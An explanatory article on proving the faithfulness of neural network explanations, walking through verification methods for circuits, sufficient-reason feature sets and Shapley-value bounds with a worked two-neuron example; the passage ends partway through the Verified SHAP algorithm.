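# Can interpretability explanations come with provable guarantees of faithfulness?

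## What would it mean to prove that an explanation is faithful?

A neural network turns an input, such as an image or a sentence, into an output by passing numbers through layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the values it receives by weights set during training, adds up the results, and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the sum. Anyone with a copy of the network can read the weights, but there may be billions of them, and reading them does not show why the network labelled one X-ray as pneumonia and the next as healthy. Interpretability is the field that tries to explain such outputs. An explanation is a simplified account of why a model gives its output, such as a set of input features, a list of importance scores, or a diagram of the internal parts that compute the output.

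An explanation can be convincing and wrong. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, imagine a chest X-ray model whose explanation links a neuron to lung opacity when the neuron actually responds to hospital-specific markings. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue for separating plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning process. A proof needs a more precise definition than this. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) lists several candidates, including the error an explanation makes in predicting the model's output and the change in output when the features it marks as important are perturbed. Faithfulness in this sense is agreement between an explanation and what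 the model computes, by a stated measure and on a stated set of inputs.

Most researchers test whether an explanation agrees with the model on a sample of inputs, which can miss the inputs where the explanation fails. A smaller group tries to prove that the two agree.

### Two kinds of explanation and their usual tests

A feature attribution is an explanation that identifies which parts of an input mattered to the output, and often by how much, such as a heat map over the pixels of a photograph or a score for every word of a review. The common test is to remove the parts that the attribution ranks highest and see how the output changes. A deletion test replaces pixels with a neutral baseline value, starting with the highest-ranked. If the attribution is faithful, the model's confidence in its prediction should drop quickly. An insertion test starts with an image made entirely of baseline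 values and restores the highest-ranked pixels first, so confidence should rise quickly. The area under the confidence curve is the score for each test. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes not needing anyone to supply a correct answer as the method's advantage.

The grade depends heavily on the baseline. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, scored more than 15 attribution methods for one image classifier on over 2,000 photographs, and the deletion ranking changed depending on whether the replacement was zeros, noise or local averages. Even for a plain linear model, they proved that overwriting with zeros makes one group of methods optimal and adding uniform noise makes a different group optimal. Insertion rankings were steadier, but 80 percent of the insertion score came from images unlike anything in the model's normal data. *Beyond Output Faithfulness*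 (2025) also points out that both tests measure only the output and put no constraint on the hidden computation that produces it.

A circuit is an explanation of that hidden computation. It is a part of the network's computation graph (the neurons, attention heads or other components and the connections between them) that someone claims produces a given behaviour. To test the claim, a researcher runs the network but replaces the activations (intermediate values) outside the circuit with constants or values from a run on another input. This is called patching or ablation. The circuit passes the test if the output barely changes.

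Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, applied the test to Llama 3.1 8B, a language model with eight billion parameters. They looked for the neurons that make a verb agree with its subject ("The parents are", "The parent is"), set every neuron outside the circuit to its mean activation over a dataset, and computed

faithfulness = (circuit − empty) / (full model − empty).

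Each term is the model's preference for the right verb over the wrong one, averaged over the test sentences, and "empty" is the score with every neuron patched. A value of 1 is perfect, and a circuit of about 200 neurons came close. Arora and colleagues used 300 sentence pairs per task to find a circuit and 40 others to evaluate it. Forty pairs are weak evidence for a claim about grammar in general, and averaging weakens it further because an overshoot on one sentence can cancel an undershoot on another.

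The choice of patch matters as much for circuits as the choice of baseline does for attributions. According to *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), patching in activations from a paired prompt misses any component whose activation differs between pairs but not within a pair. In the same paper, even one condition of causal scrubbing, a stricter test, was much harder to satisfy than mean patching. Explanations that seem valid can also contradict each other. In a case described in *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025), two teams published contradictory mechanisms for the same model on the same algorithmic task.

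These problems arise from an asymmetry that Jacovi and Goldberg described: one counterexample is enough to disprove faithfulness, but proving it could require checking the entire input space. They doubted that any method could meet that standard, because an explanation leaves information out and so must deviate from the model somewhere. They proposed measuring degrees of faithfulness for particular models, tasks and regions of the input space, instead of seeking a yes-or-no verdict.

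### What a guarantee contains

A proof is compatible with that advice, because we can specify in a theorem how much disagreement is allowed and where. Every guarantee of faithfulness has four parts: a claim, a domain, a tolerance, and a method of proof. The claim might be that a few input features determine a prediction, or that a circuit reproduces the network's output. The domain is the set of inputs or activations over which the claim holds, and the tolerance is the largest disagreement the claim permits.

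All four are visible in a definition from Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*. A circuit C of a network G is input-robust if

‖f_C(z) − f_G(z)‖ ≤ δ for every z in Z.

Here f_G is the function the network computes, and f_C is the function the circuit computes when everything outside it is patched to fixed values. The domain Z might be all images that differ from one of a set of chosen photographs by at most a small amount per pixel. The tolerance is δ, and the proof uses neural network verification, explained below.

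Each part can also make a guarantee uninformative. If δ is large enough, the statement is true of any circuit whose outputs stay finite. If Z consists of tiny neighbourhoods around ten photographs, the theorem covers no images outside them. A circuit that passes with zeros patched in may fail with mean values patched in, so the claim needs to specify the patch.

Guarantees also differ in strength. The definition just given is of the strongest type because it covers every input in the domain, so a single exception refutes it. A weaker guarantee bounds the average over a distribution of inputs, which allows even bad exceptions if they are rare. *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (2026) holds that explaining a single prediction requires a guarantee at every fixed input. If a model turns down someone's loan application, a guarantee about the average application gives them little assurance that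 the explanation of their own rejection is faithful.

An average can still be bounded with certainty. A Shapley value is an importance score that averages a feature's effect on the output over all subsets of the other features. *Verified SHAP* (Boetius, Bassan and colleagues, 2026) computes lower and upper bounds that are guaranteed to contain this value.

Guarantees from random sampling leave such a chance. Yan and colleagues treat the claim that a neuron detects a concept as a claim about a rate: how often, over the distribution of images, does the neuron fire exactly when the concept is present? If a researcher measures the rate on n independently drawn images, then with probability at least 1 − p the measured rate lies within

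√( ln(2/p) / (2n) )

of the true one. For 1,000 images and p = 0.05 the margin is 0.043. Picking the best of 1,000 candidate concepts widens it to 0.073, because the statement must then hold for all the candidates at once. The remaining 5 percent is the chance that the sample was unlucky and the statement is false. Even when it is true, it concerns a rate and does not locate the failures, and it lapses if the model later meets images from a different source.

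The choice between these strengths depends partly on what is feasible. According to the *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025), worst-case guarantees provide the strongest assurance, but probabilistic ones are more feasible for complex systems. Testing provides no formal guarantee, according to the same report.

### Neural network verification on a small example

A guarantee for every input has to cover infinitely many cases with a finite computation. Neural network verification does this by computing a proof that a network's output meets a condition for every input in a domain. A program that does this is called a verifier. Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues (2019) emphasise in *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* that verification aims to show that no counterexample can exist, which is a stronger result than failing to find one.

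A network with two inputs is enough to show the method. Let x1 and x2 each range over [0, 1], and let

h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)
h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2)
y = h1 − h2.

ReLU, a common nonlinear function in neural networks, turns negative numbers into zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. Suppose someone wants to prove that y ≥ −0.5. The claim is true, since y ranges from 0 to 2.

Verifiers start with bound propagation, which carries a range of possible values through the network layer by layer to produce a range that contains the output. In the simplest version, the ranges are intervals. To find the lower end of a weighted sum, the verifier uses the lower end of each input with a positive weight and the upper end of each input with a negative weight. It applies ReLU to each end of the interval separately.

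| Quantity | Interval bound | True range |
|---|---|---|
| x1 + x2 | [0, 2] | [0, 2] |
| x1 − x2 | [−1, 1] | [−1, 1] |
| h1 | [0, 2] | [0, 2] |
| h2 | [0, 1] | [0, 1] |
| y = h1 − h2 | [−1, 2] | [0, 2] |

Every line is exact except the last, which combines the intervals for h1 and h2 while ignoring that both neurons depend on the same inputs. An output of −1 would need h1 = 0 and h2 = 1 together, but h1 is 0 only at (0, 0) and h2 is 1 only at (1, 0). The computation therefore shows only that y lies in [−1, 2], which does not prove that y ≥ −0.5.

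A method is sound if it never certifies a false claim. Interval propagation is sound because the range it computes always contains the true range. The bound here is loose, meaning far from the true value. A tight bound is close to the true value, and a vacuous one is so far off that it carries no information, like a proof that an accuracy lies between 0 and 100 percent. A method is complete if, given enough time, it can prove or disprove every claim it can express. Interval propagation is incomplete, so it can raise a false alarm, in which the computed range violates the condition although the network never does.

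One improvement is to propagate linear expressions instead of numbers. Since x1 − x2 lies between −1 and 1, h2 never exceeds the linear expression (x1 − x2 + 1)/2. Substituting that expression gives y ≥ 0.5·x1 + 1.5·x2 − 0.5, which is at least −0.5. This is just enough to prove the claim, but not to prove y ≥ −0.1, which is also true.

Splitting the problem into two cases removes the slack. Where x1 ≥ x2, the second neuron is active, h2 equals x1 − x2, and y = (x1 + x2) − (x1 − x2) = 2·x2, which is never negative. Where x1 < x2, the second neuron outputs zero and y = x1 + x2, which is also never negative. The two cases cover the whole square, so y ≥ 0 everywhere and the original claim follows. The split works because the verifier keeps the linear expressions. If it kept only intervals, the case x1 ≥ x2 would still have h1 in [0, 2] and h2 in [0, 1], and the lower bound on y would still be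 −1. *Closing the Loop* (2026) describes a similar difficulty at full scale, where verifiers that bound each neuron independently gain little from a split until they build its condition into the bounds.

A verifier can also split the input ranges. Halving both ranges gives four smaller squares, on which plain intervals yield lower bounds for y of −0.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 0.5. These bounds are enough to prove the claim. Halving again would raise the lowest bound to −0.25, but would require checking sixteen squares.

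Branch-and-bound turns these moves into an algorithm. The verifier computes bounds for the whole problem and stops if they suffice. If not, it splits the problem, on a neuron or on an input, and bounds each piece. It discards the pieces whose bounds prove the claim and keeps splitting the rest until none remain or it finds an input that violates the claim. Bunel and colleagues showed that several earlier verifiers were special cases of this scheme. The scheme is complete for ReLU networks because the network is linear once every neuron's state is fixed, but the number of pieces can grow exponentially with the number of neurons.

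Verifiers of this kind now handle far larger networks. In Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, the winning program, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, 1,982 by proof and 1,182 by counterexample. It combines optimised linear bounds with branch-and-bound on graphics processors. The networks ranged from about a hundred parameters to 138 million, but these counts overstate what verifiers can do. The designers of one benchmark used transformers, the architecture behind language models, and limited them to two or three layers and fewer than 80,000 parameters because they are so hard to verify.

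A verifier with a provably sound algorithm can still give wrong answers because of bugs. Ladner and colleagues recorded incorrect answers or missing counterexamples from eight of the thirteen programs, including 955 from one early-stage entry and one from α,β-CROWN. Rounding is another weak point, because many verification algorithms assume exact arithmetic, which computers do not perform. The organisers eventually want to require verifiers to produce a proof whenever they report that no counterexample exists.

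### What sampling misses

Suppose someone explains the small network by the circuit "h1 alone", with h2 patched to zero. At the input (0.2, 0.9), the network has h1 = 1.1 and h2 = 0, so the network and the circuit both output y = 1.1. They match exactly wherever x2 ≥ x1, which is half of the square. But at (1, 0), the network outputs 0 and the circuit outputs 1.

The circuit's error equals the value of h2, so guarantees of every strength are easy to work out. The maximum error over all inputs is 1, and the average over the square is 1/6. Measuring the error at 1,000 random points gives an estimate of that average that is within 0.043 with 95 percent confidence. Of these results, only the maximum shows how large the error can be on a single input.

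If the tolerance is 0.9, the circuit's error exceeds it only in the corner where x1 − x2 is greater than 0.9. That corner is half a percent of the square, so a tester who draws 100 points at random has a 61 percent chance of missing it. Test sets in practice are often less varied than random draws. If a template produced only inputs with x2 ≥ x1, no number of them would expose the error. Mean patching can also hide it. With h2 fixed at its mean of 1/6, the circuit and the network have the same average output, 5/6, but the error at (1, 0) is still 5/6.

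Given the claim that the error of "h1 alone" stays within 0.9, a complete verifier would return a counterexample such as (1, 0). It would certify the same circuit with a tolerance of 1, or with a tolerance of 0 on the half of the square where x2 ≥ x1. Circuits in trained networks often fail such checks too. Hadad and colleagues found that only 9.5 to 46.5 percent of the circuits they had selected by sampling, depending on the image dataset, stayed within tolerance throughout the surrounding region.

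## Can we prove that a few input features settle a prediction?

A sufficient reason is a set of input features whose values guarantee the prediction, whatever values the other features take within the domain. *A unified logical framework for explanations in classifier systems* (2021) gives the example of Alice, whose application a classifier rejects. The features "not male" and "does not own property" are a sufficient reason for the rejection if the classifier rejects every applicant who has both. Logicians also call a sufficient reason an abductive explanation.

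Write x for the input, f(x) for the predicted class and S for a set of features. S is a sufficient reason for f(x) on a domain D if

f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ in D that agrees with x on all the features in S.

The features outside S can take any value. Fixing every feature always settles the prediction, because x is then the only possible input, so the aim is to fix as few as possible.

D can be the whole input space, where each free feature can take any value in its range, or a small neighbourhood of x, where no free feature changes by more than a radius ε. A proof for the whole space also holds for every radius, but a proof for one radius does not cover larger changes.

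### From prime implicants to VeriX

The idea comes from prime implicants in Boolean logic. A prime implicant of a formula is a set of variable assignments that guarantees the formula is true, where the guarantee fails if any assignment is removed. *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers* (Andy Shih, Arthur Choi and Adnan Darwiche, 2018) applied this idea to classifiers, defining an explanation of a decision as a minimal set of input features that makes all the others irrelevant. The method applied only to Bayesian networks, which are models built from conditional probabilities, and it compiled the classifier into a logical form that could grow exponentially.

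Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2018), in *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, dropped the compilation step and instead wrote the model as a set of constraints for a general-purpose solver. The on-or-off behaviour of a ReLU is easy to write in this form. The solver checks whether any input agrees with x on the fixed features but gets a different prediction. If none does, the fixed features are sufficient.

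In both of these papers the free features could take any value. Wu, Wu and Barrett (2022) argued in *VeriX* that this may be too coarse to be useful, and limited the changes to a radius ε. Emanuele La Malfa and colleagues had set similar limits for text classifiers in 2021, mainly by letting each word change only to one of its nearest neighbours. *VeriX* also covers models that output a number, by allowing the output to change by up to a chosen δ. For a handwritten digit that a network read as a 2, the sufficient reason included some of the dark background as well as the stroke. Wu and colleagues suggest that whitening those background pixels could turn the 2 into a 0 or a 3.

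### The deletion algorithm

The standard way to find a sufficient reason starts with every feature fixed and tries to free them one at a time. At each step, the algorithm frees one more feature, keeps the already free features free, and runs a verifier. If the verifier proves that the prediction cannot change, the new feature stays free. If the verifier finds a counterexample, the algorithm fixes that feature at its original value again and adds it to the explanation. An input with n features takes n verifier runs.

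The small network from the previous section shows the steps. On the unit square, its output simplifies to y = x2 + min(x1, x2), which is 1.1 at the input (0.2, 0.9). Suppose the prediction is "positive" whenever y ≥ 0.5, and each free feature can take any value from 0 to 1.

1. Free x1 and keep x2 at 0.9. Interval propagation puts h1 between 0.9 and 1.9 and h2 between 0 and 0.1, so y is at least 0.8. The prediction cannot change, and x1 stays free.
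2. Free x2 as well. The verifier finds the counterexample (0, 0), where y = 0. The algorithm fixes x2 again.

Therefore, x2 alone is a sufficient reason. Testing the features in the opposite order gives the same answer. With x1 fixed at 0.2, the input (0.2, 0.1) has y = 0.2, which is negative, so x1 alone is not sufficient.

One pass is enough to make the explanation subset-minimal, meaning that removing any feature would break the guarantee. The counterexample that kept a feature in the explanation changes only that feature and features that were already free. Later steps only free more features, so the same counterexample remains possible at the end. Wu and colleagues return these counterexamples to the user without extra computation, so each feature in the explanation comes with an example of how the prediction can change if that feature is also freed.

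The minimal sufficient reasons change when the domain is smaller. If x1 and x2 can move by at most ε from (0.2, 0.9) without leaving the square, they are as follows.

| Radius ε | Minimal sufficient reasons |
|---|---|
| up to 0.4 | the empty set |
| above 0.4 and up to 0.6 | {x1} and {x2} |
| above 0.6 | {x2} |

For ε up to 0.4, the prediction is positive throughout the neighbourhood, so no feature needs to be fixed. At ε = 0.5, the lowest corner of the neighbourhood is (0, 0.4), where y = 0.4, but fixing either feature alone keeps y at 0.6 or more. The deletion algorithm then returns whichever feature it tests last.

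### Smallest reasons and contrastive explanations

A subset-minimal reason may be much larger than the smallest one. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the features x2 and x3 are sufficient together but neither is sufficient alone, so the pair is subset-minimal, even though x1 is sufficient by itself.

Finding a smallest reason involves contrastive explanations. A contrastive explanation is a minimal set of features that can be changed to alter the prediction while all the others stay fixed. In the small network at ε = 0.5, changing either feature alone can't alter the prediction but changing both can, so the only contrastive explanation is {x1, x2}. Over the whole square, it is {x2}.

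Every sufficient reason must contain at least one feature from each contrastive explanation. If it missed one, all of that explanation's features would be free and the prediction could change. Conversely, if a set S is not sufficient, some change to the features outside S alters the prediction, so those features include a contrastive explanation that S misses. A hitting set of a collection of sets shares at least one member with each of them. The minimal sufficient reasons are therefore exactly the minimal hitting sets of the contrastive explanations. At ε = 0.5 the minimal hitting sets of {x1, x2} are {x1} and {x2}, which matches the table. According to *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022), the corresponding duality in Boolean logic gives a way to list the counterexamples to a predicted class.

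Ignatiev and colleagues use hitting sets to find a smallest reason. Their algorithm starts with an empty collection of sets and, in each round, proposes a smallest hitting set for the collection. If the solver proves the proposal sufficient, the algorithm stops. Otherwise the solver returns a counterexample, and the features it changes become a new set in the collection. For the small network at ε = 0.5, the first proposal is the empty set. The counterexample (0, 0.4) changes both features, so the next proposal is {x1} or {x2}, and the proof succeeds. Every sufficient reason has to hit every set in the collection, so no smaller reason can exist.

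The number of rounds can grow exponentially with the number of features. Researchers working on neural networks therefore usually settle for subset-minimal reasons, which need only one verifier run per feature.

### What larger networks cost

Heuristic tools can produce similar-looking explanations in about a second by sampling. In *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025) checked two of them, Anchors and SIS, on 100 images each from MNIST (handwritten digits), GTSRB (traffic signs) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs). The features Anchors selected were sufficient for 25 percent of the digits, 17 percent of the signs and 3 percent of the photographs. SIS did worse on all three. These tools aim for sets that are nearly sufficient, so a worst-case test is stricter than their goal, but a user who read their output as a guarantee would usually be wrong.

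The same paper reduces the computation needed for verified explanations by running the verifier on a smaller network. The method merges neurons that behave alike and replaces each output number with a range that always contains the original network's output. Any set of features that is sufficient for the merged network is also sufficient for the original, but the reverse is not always true. In a toy example with one feature fixed, the merged network's output ranges are 17 to 59 for the predicted class and 4 to 28 for its rival. These ranges overlap, so the check is inconclusive. After the method splits one of the merged neurons, the ranges become 37 to 55 and 8 to 22. They no longer overlap, so the feature is sufficient.

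This abstraction-refinement method reaches the same minimal explanation as plain deletion if both run to the end. It cut the average time from 208 to 122 seconds on MNIST, and from 6.5 to 2.8 hours on GTSRB. With a limit of 100 seconds per MNIST image, it narrowed the explanation to an average of 204 of the image's 784 pixels, compared with 409 for plain deletion.

FAME frees many features in one calculation. Testing each feature separately and then freeing all those that pass would be unsound, because features can be safe to free alone but not together, as x1 and x2 are in the small network at ε = 0.5. Boumazouza and colleagues use linear bounds on the network to calculate the most that moving each feature can help a rival class catch up with the predicted one. The prediction is safe if, for every rival, the total over the freed features stays within the available margin.

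One of their examples has two rival classes, with margins of 10 and 20. Freeing feature A uses up 2 of the first margin and 8 of the second, feature B uses up 7 and 4, and feature C uses up 3 and 3. A greedy procedure finds the largest fraction of either margin that each feature would use up, then frees the feature with the lowest such fraction. It frees C and then A, which together use up 5 of the first margin and 11 of the second. Freeing B too would raise the first total to 12, over the margin of 10, so B stays fixed.

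FAME then recomputes the bounds on a smaller domain, in which only a limited number of additional features may move, and repeats the procedure. One test used a CIFAR-10 ResNet, a network with shortcut connections between layers, with two residual blocks and ε set to 2/255 of the colour range. A single round freed about 5 of the 1,024 pixels on average, while repeated rounds freed 476 and took about 32 minutes per image. The full pipeline adds a last test of individual pixels, but the paper reports a lower average of 241 freed pixels for it and doesn't explain the drop. In both cases most of the image stayed in the explanation, and nobody knows how far these explanations are from minimal because exact methods ran out of time or memory.

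On smaller networks, FAME can be compared with VeriX+, a faster successor to VeriX. For a convolutional network on traffic signs, FAME left 322 features fixed after 7 seconds, while VeriX+ left 338 after 185 seconds. On a fully connected network for the same signs, FAME's explanations were larger, with 333 features against 313 for VeriX+.

#### When the verifier cannot decide

The deletion algorithm proves minimality only if the verifier can decide every case. At ε = 0.4, the small network needs no fixed features, but when both features are free, interval propagation shows only that y ≥ 0.4, which falls short of 0.5. An algorithm that relied on this bound would keep x2, so its explanation would be sufficient but larger than necessary.

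Such cases are the norm in large networks. De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2026) report in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* that earlier methods could compute provably minimal explanations only for networks with 20 to 60 ReLUs. They ran the usual procedure on a network with about 230,000 ReLUs, allowing 60 seconds per verifier run. It took hours per image and found no counterexamples, so every pixel in the explanation was there because the verifier had run out of time.

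Their remedy, a verifier-optimal explanation, separates the features that the verifier has shown to matter from those it could not settle. If the verifier times out on a feature, the algorithm labels it "unknown" and lets it keep varying while it tests the remaining features, so the search for counterexamples covers more inputs. In their example of a tumour classifier with nine inputs, the usual procedure finds a counterexample for x6, times out on x7 and x9, and proves that x8 can vary freely. The new procedure labels x7 unknown and, with x7 still varying, finds counterexamples for x8 and x9. The final explanation has four features instead of three, but three of the four now come with evidence that they matter, and fixing all four still guarantees the prediction.

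De Palma and colleagues combine this definition with a faster algorithm called FaVeX. FaVeX reuses work from one verifier run in the next and starts each search for a counterexample from the candidate that came closest in the previous search. The table gives its results on MNIST, where pixel values run from 0 to 1. The two smaller networks use the usual definition, and the two larger ones use the verifier-optimal definition.

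| ReLUs in the network | Radius ε | Pixels in the explanation, of 784 | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.1 | 71 | 21 seconds |
| 100 | 0.2 | 83 | 48 seconds |
| about 25,000 | 0.25 | 255 | 10 minutes |
| about 230,000 | 0.25 | 457 | 74 minutes |

The radius and the training method vary between rows, so the growth in explanation size is not due to network size alone. The last row is an average over only three images. De Palma and colleagues took that network from research on training for verified robustness, and that training makes proofs easier. On CIFAR-10, a network of the same design needed 733 pixels and 1.8 hours.

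#### Networks built to be explained

A different approach is to choose a model whose structure makes the proof easy. A neural additive model runs a separate small network f_i on each feature and adds up the results:

f(x) = β + f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + … + f_n(x_n).

For a yes-or-no decision, the model predicts "yes" when the sum is at least zero. Because the features do not interact, the maximum reductions from freeing each one add up. Suppose the sum is 5.5 and the four features can lower it by at most 1, 1, 2 and 5. Freeing the first three lowers it by at most 4, so fixing the fourth is enough to guarantee a "yes". An algorithm that freed the fourth feature first could be left with a sum of only 0.5, so it would have to fix the other three.

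*Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) turns this into an algorithm. A verifier bounds the worst drop for each f_i closely enough to rank the features, and a binary search along the ranking finds how many can vary without changing the prediction. The number of runs the search needs on the full model grows only logarithmically with the number of features, and the result is provably a smallest sufficient reason.

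On three tabular datasets, covering breast cancer and credit, the smallest reasons averaged between 3.8 and 5.6 features. Deletion in the original feature order gave reasons with 12 to 17. Deletion in order of sensitivity nearly matched the smallest reasons on one of the credit datasets, with 3.82 features compared with 3.76. The additive algorithm was faster than deletion on two of the datasets but slower on FICO HELOC, a home-loan dataset, where it took 318 seconds and deletion took 146 or 250, depending on the order.

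The small networks f_i are easy to plot, but a person cannot reliably read the explanation off the curves, because narrow dips between sampled points can reverse a decision. When Bassan and colleagues replaced every verifier run with 1,000 evenly spaced samples, only 31 percent of the resulting explanations on one credit dataset and 25 percent on HELOC were sufficient. Because its structure is additive, the model cannot represent interactions between features and is no substitute for an image classifier.

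### Do the free features take unrealistic values?

If the free features can take any values, the proof has to cover impossible applicants, such as a 19-year-old with 30 years of employment. In *Formally Explaining Neural Network Classification*, Kolárik, Fedyukovich and colleagues limit each feature to a finite interval because a network behaves unpredictably on inputs far outside the range of its training data. These limits exclude extreme values of individual features but not impossible combinations.

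The guarantee still holds when the domain includes impossible inputs, because a set of features that is sufficient on a large domain is also sufficient on every part of it, including the realistic part. But impossible inputs make explanations longer and can make them misleading, because a feature may stay in the explanation only to rule out a counterexample that never occurs. In the small network, suppose x2 were never below 0.3 in real data. Then x1 = 0.2 would be sufficient by itself, but an analysis of the whole square would reject it because of inputs like (0.2, 0.1).

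A small radius excludes the most extreme inputs, but it can also exclude the changes that matter most. Wu and colleagues motivate their work with a skin-disease classifier whose explanation mentions only the lesions, although patients with similar lesions and different skin tones get different diagnoses. Because a different skin tone changes many pixels by a large amount, a proof that lets each pixel change by at most 5 percent of its range could confirm that the lesions are sufficient without detecting the bias. The inputs within a small radius aren't necessarily realistic either, since most are the original photograph with noise added.

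The more direct solution is to restrict the domain to realistic inputs. The definition allows any domain, and for tabular data a rule such as "years of employment cannot exceed age" is easy to write as a constraint. For photographs, nobody has a formula that separates realistic images from unrealistic ones. A generative model could be used instead, but the guarantee would then cover only the images that model can produce, which may leave out real ones.

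### Explanations that are too long, and too many of them

An explanation that contains 457 of 784 pixels is true, but few people could use it. De Palma and colleagues concede that explanations covering much of the image are too coarse to be meaningful, but reply that the pixels with counterexamples form a smaller and more informative core. In one of their examples, these pixels suggest how the digit could turn into another. The reply is only partly convincing, because the core still averaged 207 pixels on the largest network, and which pixels belong to it depends on the order of testing. An explanation can also be long because the network's decision really does depend on many pixels at once. But as long as 249 pixels are unknown, a reader cannot tell how much of the length comes from the network and how much from the verifier.

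An explanation can be shorter and more general if it doesn't have to fix inputs at exact values. Kolárik and colleagues describe a network with three inputs between 0 and 4 that assigns the input (1, 1, 3) to class c1. Fixing x1 = 1 and x3 = 3 guarantees that class, but so does the much broader condition x1 + x3 ≥ 4, which shows that only the sum of the two matters in the region it covers. Kolárik and colleagues call such a condition a space explanation. This one is easy to read, but an inequality over hundreds of pixels would not be.

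In the same network, fixing x1 and x2 at their original values is also sufficient, and so is fixing x2 and x3. All three pairs are minimal and the same size, so choosing a smallest explanation does not single one out, and no feature appears in all three. In larger networks, the order in which features are tested can greatly change the length of the explanation. For one traffic-sign network with 100 ReLUs, De Palma and colleagues obtained explanations averaging 852 pixels with the order from VeriX and 287 with their own.

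Whoever chooses the order can therefore influence which features the explanation mentions. But if any sufficient reason leaves out Alice's sex, changing her sex alone cannot reverse the decision, whatever other reasons exist. A minimal reason that includes her sex does not prove that her sex was necessary, because another reason might omit it. An auditor can check this with one more verifier run that lets her sex vary and fixes every other feature. If the verifier finds a counterexample, every sufficient reason includes her sex. If it proves that none exists, the other features are a sufficient reason without it.

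## Can feature-importance scores be proved correct?

Unlike sufficient reasons, feature-importance scores measure how much each feature mattered. The best known are Shapley values, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in the early 1950s as a way to divide the winnings of a cooperative game among its players. In an explanation, the players are the input features and the winnings are the model's output. The software tool SHAP made these scores popular.

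The calculation starts from a value function v, which assigns a number to every set S of features. In the simplest version, v(S) is the network's output when the features in S keep their values from the input x and all the others take their values from a baseline input. With n features, the score of feature i is

φ_i = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · ( v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ),

where the sum runs over every set S that does not contain i. The difference on the right is the marginal effect of i on S. The factor in front of it is the probability that, if the features arrive in a random order, exactly those in S arrive before i. The score is therefore the average change in output when feature i arrives.

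The small network from the earlier sections computes y = x2 + min(x1, x2) on the unit square. The values for the input (0.2, 0.9) and the baseline (0, 0) are as follows.

| Features kept | Input to the network | v(S) |
|---|---|---|
| none | (0, 0) | 0 |
| x1 | (0.2, 0) | 0 |
| x2 | (0, 0.9) | 0.9 |
| both | (0.2, 0.9) | 1.1 |

φ_1 = ½(0 − 0) + ½(1.1 − 0.9) = 0.1
φ_2 = ½(0.9 − 0) + ½(1.1 − 0) = 1.0

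The scores add up to 1.1, the difference between the output at the input and at the baseline. Shapley values always have this property.

The number of feature subsets grows from four with two features to more than 10^18 with 60. Computing exact scores for neural networks is #P-hard, so most users rely on estimates.

### Estimates from sampled subsets

KernelSHAP, the best-known estimator, fits scores by weighted least squares. By this measure, Shapley values are the scores that best predict v(S) when added up over the features in S, given that all the scores must add up to the right total. In the example, the two scores must sum to 1.1 and be as close as possible to 0 for x1 alone and 0.9 for x2 alone. The best fit misses each target by 0.1, which gives 0.1 and 1.0 again. KernelSHAP fits the scores to a random sample of subsets instead of all of them.

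Musco and Witter (2024), in *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling*, changed how the subsets are drawn. KernelSHAP favours very small and very large subsets. With ten features, it draws subsets of size 1 almost three times as often as subsets of size 5. Their method, LeverageSHAP, draws every size equally often, which matches how much each subset matters to the least-squares fit. They proved that a number of model evaluations of order n log(n/δ) + n/(εδ) is enough to guarantee, with probability at least 1 − δ, that

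‖estimate − φ‖² ≤ ε · γ · ‖φ‖².

Here γ measures how poorly the best additive scores fit the values v(S), so it is large when features interact strongly. According to Musco and Witter, Tyler Chen and colleagues later established finite-sample guarantees for KernelSHAP too, in a 2025 paper.

This theorem shows how the error shrinks as the sample grows, but it does not give a user an error bar, because computing γ requires the true scores, which the user is trying to find. The bound also covers the total squared error over all features, so a feature with a small score could still get the wrong sign. The proof applies to a version of the algorithm in which the number of subsets of each size is random, whereas the released code fixes those numbers in advance. Musco and Witter believe the guarantee also holds for this version but have not proved it.

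In the paper's experiments, LeverageSHAP had about half the error of the optimised KernelSHAP in the SHAP library. On the hardest of eight datasets, with ten model evaluations per feature, its squared error averaged 1.4 percent of the squared size of the scores, compared with 2.3 percent for optimised KernelSHAP. LeverageSHAP's error was therefore still about 12 percent of the scores' overall magnitude. The models were ensembles of decision trees, for which exact scores are quick to compute, so the results may not carry over to neural networks.

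Small errors can also change a ranking when scores are close. In *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) compared the SHAP tool's scores with exact Shapley values on a class of classifiers that includes binary decision trees. They found that the two rankings almost never matched.

The algorithm in *Improving KernelSHAP* (2020) returns a standard error with each estimated score and stops when the largest standard error is small compared with the spread of the scores. But a standard error measures how much estimates vary from sample to sample, and the true score can be several standard errors from the estimate.

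### How Verified SHAP bounds a score

Verified SHAP, the algorithm of Boetius and colleagues, applies branch-and-bound to sets of features:

1. Start with a single branch that contains every subset of the other features.
2. Compute a lower and an upper bound on the marginal effect of feature i over all the subsets in the branch.
3. Multiply both bounds by the total weight of those subsets in the Shapley formula, and add up the results over all branches. The two sums enclose the score.
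4. If the interval is too wide, choose a branch and a feature j. Split the branch into the subsets that include j and those that exclude it, and return to step 2.

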